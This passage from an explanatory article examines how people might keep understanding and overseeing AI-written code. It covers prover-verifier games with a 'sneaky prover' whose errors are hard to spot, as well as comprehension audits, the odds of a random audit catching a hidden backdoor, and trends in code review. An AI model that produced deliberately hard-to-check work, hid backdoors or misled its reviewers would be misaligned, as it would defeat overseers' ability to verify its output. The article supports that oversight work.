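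As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. This result is fairly solid because it rests on about 16,000 verdicts from 75 contractors, leaving out four people who did no better than chance. In a pilot study, people also found it harder to spot the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their results.

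The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The method also needed a verifier of a suitable size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

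The contractors could probably have solved these problems themselves with a little more time, and the researchers already had the answers. Nobody has the answers for a program beyond human understanding. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers would also be clear on problems without them, but they didn't test this.

### One model to solve and another to explain

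Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy might disappear if one model solved the problem and another explained the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answers, so that a small verifier could check them.

The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translator's versions were correct for 56.9%. A model trained on Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. That comparison may overstate the translator's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

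Checking that the translation matches the original would be much harder for code than for mathematics. The answer to a mathematics problem is one number, which a computer can compare instantly. Two programs match only if they behave the same way on every input, and no general procedure can confirm that. A company could avoid the comparison by running the clear translation and discarding the original. It would then have to check only the program it could read, though that program might be slower.

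*Neural Interactive Proofs (2024)* describes tests of related games on short programs, some with a subtle bug that another model had inserted. Most of the games reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged, compared with when it worked alone. This is encouraging for code, but the verifier was a model, so the results don't show how well people would do.

### Ninety minutes without an AI's help

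Even a readable program can be too long for one person to understand, so Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test what a team understands collectively. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. The contribution may include many pull requests, or the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once. The auditors would study the code and its history, then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

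The contributors have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display code, but not to analyse it or answer for them. For every important part of the work, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands.

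The auditors can pass the contribution, pass it on condition that the team fills certain gaps, or fail it. After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores any run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see the code for this, the team finds that the program fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the finished ones. An unfinished run could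 therefore have been chosen as the best, and nobody knows whether one has been. The team fails the audit, even though somebody had reviewed every pull request and the automatic checks had all passed.

Auditors of the payroll system could expose the backup tool in the same way by asking where the program checks a customer's identity before each deletion.

A team can pass the audit without doing good work, because the audit tests understanding rather than judgement. In a second invented case, an engineer dismisses an odd test result for a bad reason, but can describe what they did and admits under questioning that they can't justify the dismissal. The engineer's team passes with some recommendations.

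### How many audits are enough

Auditors could examine only a small share of a company's work. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, then n audits chosen at random will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough to find a failure 99% of the time. This is right, since 1 − 0.75^17 is about 0.99. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits would find one 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits.

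The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, they would find at least one failure in 17 audits about 90% of the time in the first case. Even 17 passes in a row would not prove that every contribution was good enough to pass, because this would still happen about 5% of the time if 16% of contributions were bad enough to fail.

Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is generally losing its understanding of its code, but they are unlikely to find a particular fault. If one of 1,000 contributions contains a backdoor, a random audit of 17 has a 1.7% chance of including it. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing some contributions because they look risky, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend.

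Nobody has tried these audits yet. The researchers propose a trial of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. One aim is to see whether auditors who grade the same team separately agree at least 90% of the time.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are already paying less attention to code. They compared merged pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026, using 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They counted comments only on changes that a person had reviewed.

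| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Other | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

High-volume accounts are those that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied, whether or not they used AI. "Other" changes probably include many that programmers wrote with AI tools that leave no trace.

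A few very busy projects explain much of the difference in review rates, so the rates are less worrying than they look. In the table, projects with more changes count for more. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors instead, the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared, with both at 78% in June 2026. The same weighting puts high-volume accounts at 44%, about where they were in early 2024, although the margins of error are wide.

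Comments per line fell partly because changes got longer. The average reviewed change in the "other" group grew from about 370 lines to 600, so comments per line fell by more than half while comments per change fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. In June 2026, AI-assisted changes received about 1.11 comments each, almost the same as the others. Some of the fall may also be harmless, for instance if AI reviewers had already pointed out the obvious problems.

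Reviewers comment slightly less on each change than they used to, and the changes are much longer. But they don't seem to be neglecting AI-assisted changes in particular.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at understanding code if they stop writing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't. On average, they weren't significantly faster.

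Reading code and finding bugs are the skills a reviewer needs most. But these developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. The experiments are better evidence about the next generation of reviewers, who may never acquire those skills. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models.

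Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. They would test people regularly without AI help and have institutions step in when understanding falls too low. The idea is reasonable, but the threshold is hard to locate. Bodkin and colleagues leave this largely to the auditors, who can fail a team for a single critical gap in its knowledge but have to decide what counts as critical.

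### The price of waiting

One objection is that understanding all the code would use up most of the time saved by having AI write it. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken about 6,000 hours. Reading every line Claude produced would take 5,000 hours.

People can understand a program well enough for many purposes without reading all of it. The audits focus on its design and how its most important parts behave. People can gain some of that understanding before the code exists. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set rules for their agents in advance and worked out plans with them, which should leave reviewers less to discover.

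Still, the 150 hours of staff time in the proposed trial cover little more than the meetings. A team that doesn't understand its code would also have to study it or produce less. Ten engineers who each reviewed code for two hours a day could cover about a million lines a year. A company could reasonably keep to that pace for code that handles salaries or trains new models, and let prototypes grow faster than people can review them.

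Competition makes this harder. A laboratory that waits for its engineers to understand the code may fall behind one that doesn't, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies have their own reasons to keep track of what they build, but think the best protection would be a legal requirement for every competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes testing what the staff understand, and a voluntary test that could stop a release would probably be among the first things a laboratory dropped in a close race.

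### Rehearsed answers

Teams might also study just enough to pass. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by giving little notice, asking follow-up questions and looking for records of what people understood when they approved the work. They also want companies to promise not to punish staff for failing, so people have less reason to bluff. These are good precautions against cramming. The invented team failed only because the auditors asked follow-up questions.

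They work less well when people sincerely believe a wrong explanation. Engineers who learned how a program works from the model that wrote it could explain it fluently while repeating the model's mistakes or lies. The auditors would notice only if they compared the explanation with the code, as they did with the unfinished runs. To catch a hidden backdoor, they would have to check the part of the code that contains it.

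### Results without understanding

Some people would say that results matter more than understanding. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they worked, because they could see that patients slept and woke up. If AI-written code fails less often than human-written code, rejecting it just because nobody can explain it seems perverse.

This argument works well for code whose failures are visible, rare and easy to repair. It is weaker for a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or for faulty code that helps to train a new model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such a fault may be impossible to detect in the finished model, and that removing it would require expensive retraining. They also cite a 2014 study of three software projects, in which participation in code review helped to predict how many defects appeared after release.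 This suggests that human attention improves results, though people wrote the code in that study.

Bodkin and colleagues would drop the requirement for human oversight if someone made a strong case that a system was safe without it. Until then, a program built on ideas no person could understand would fail every audit, however well it worked, and people would have to do without it.
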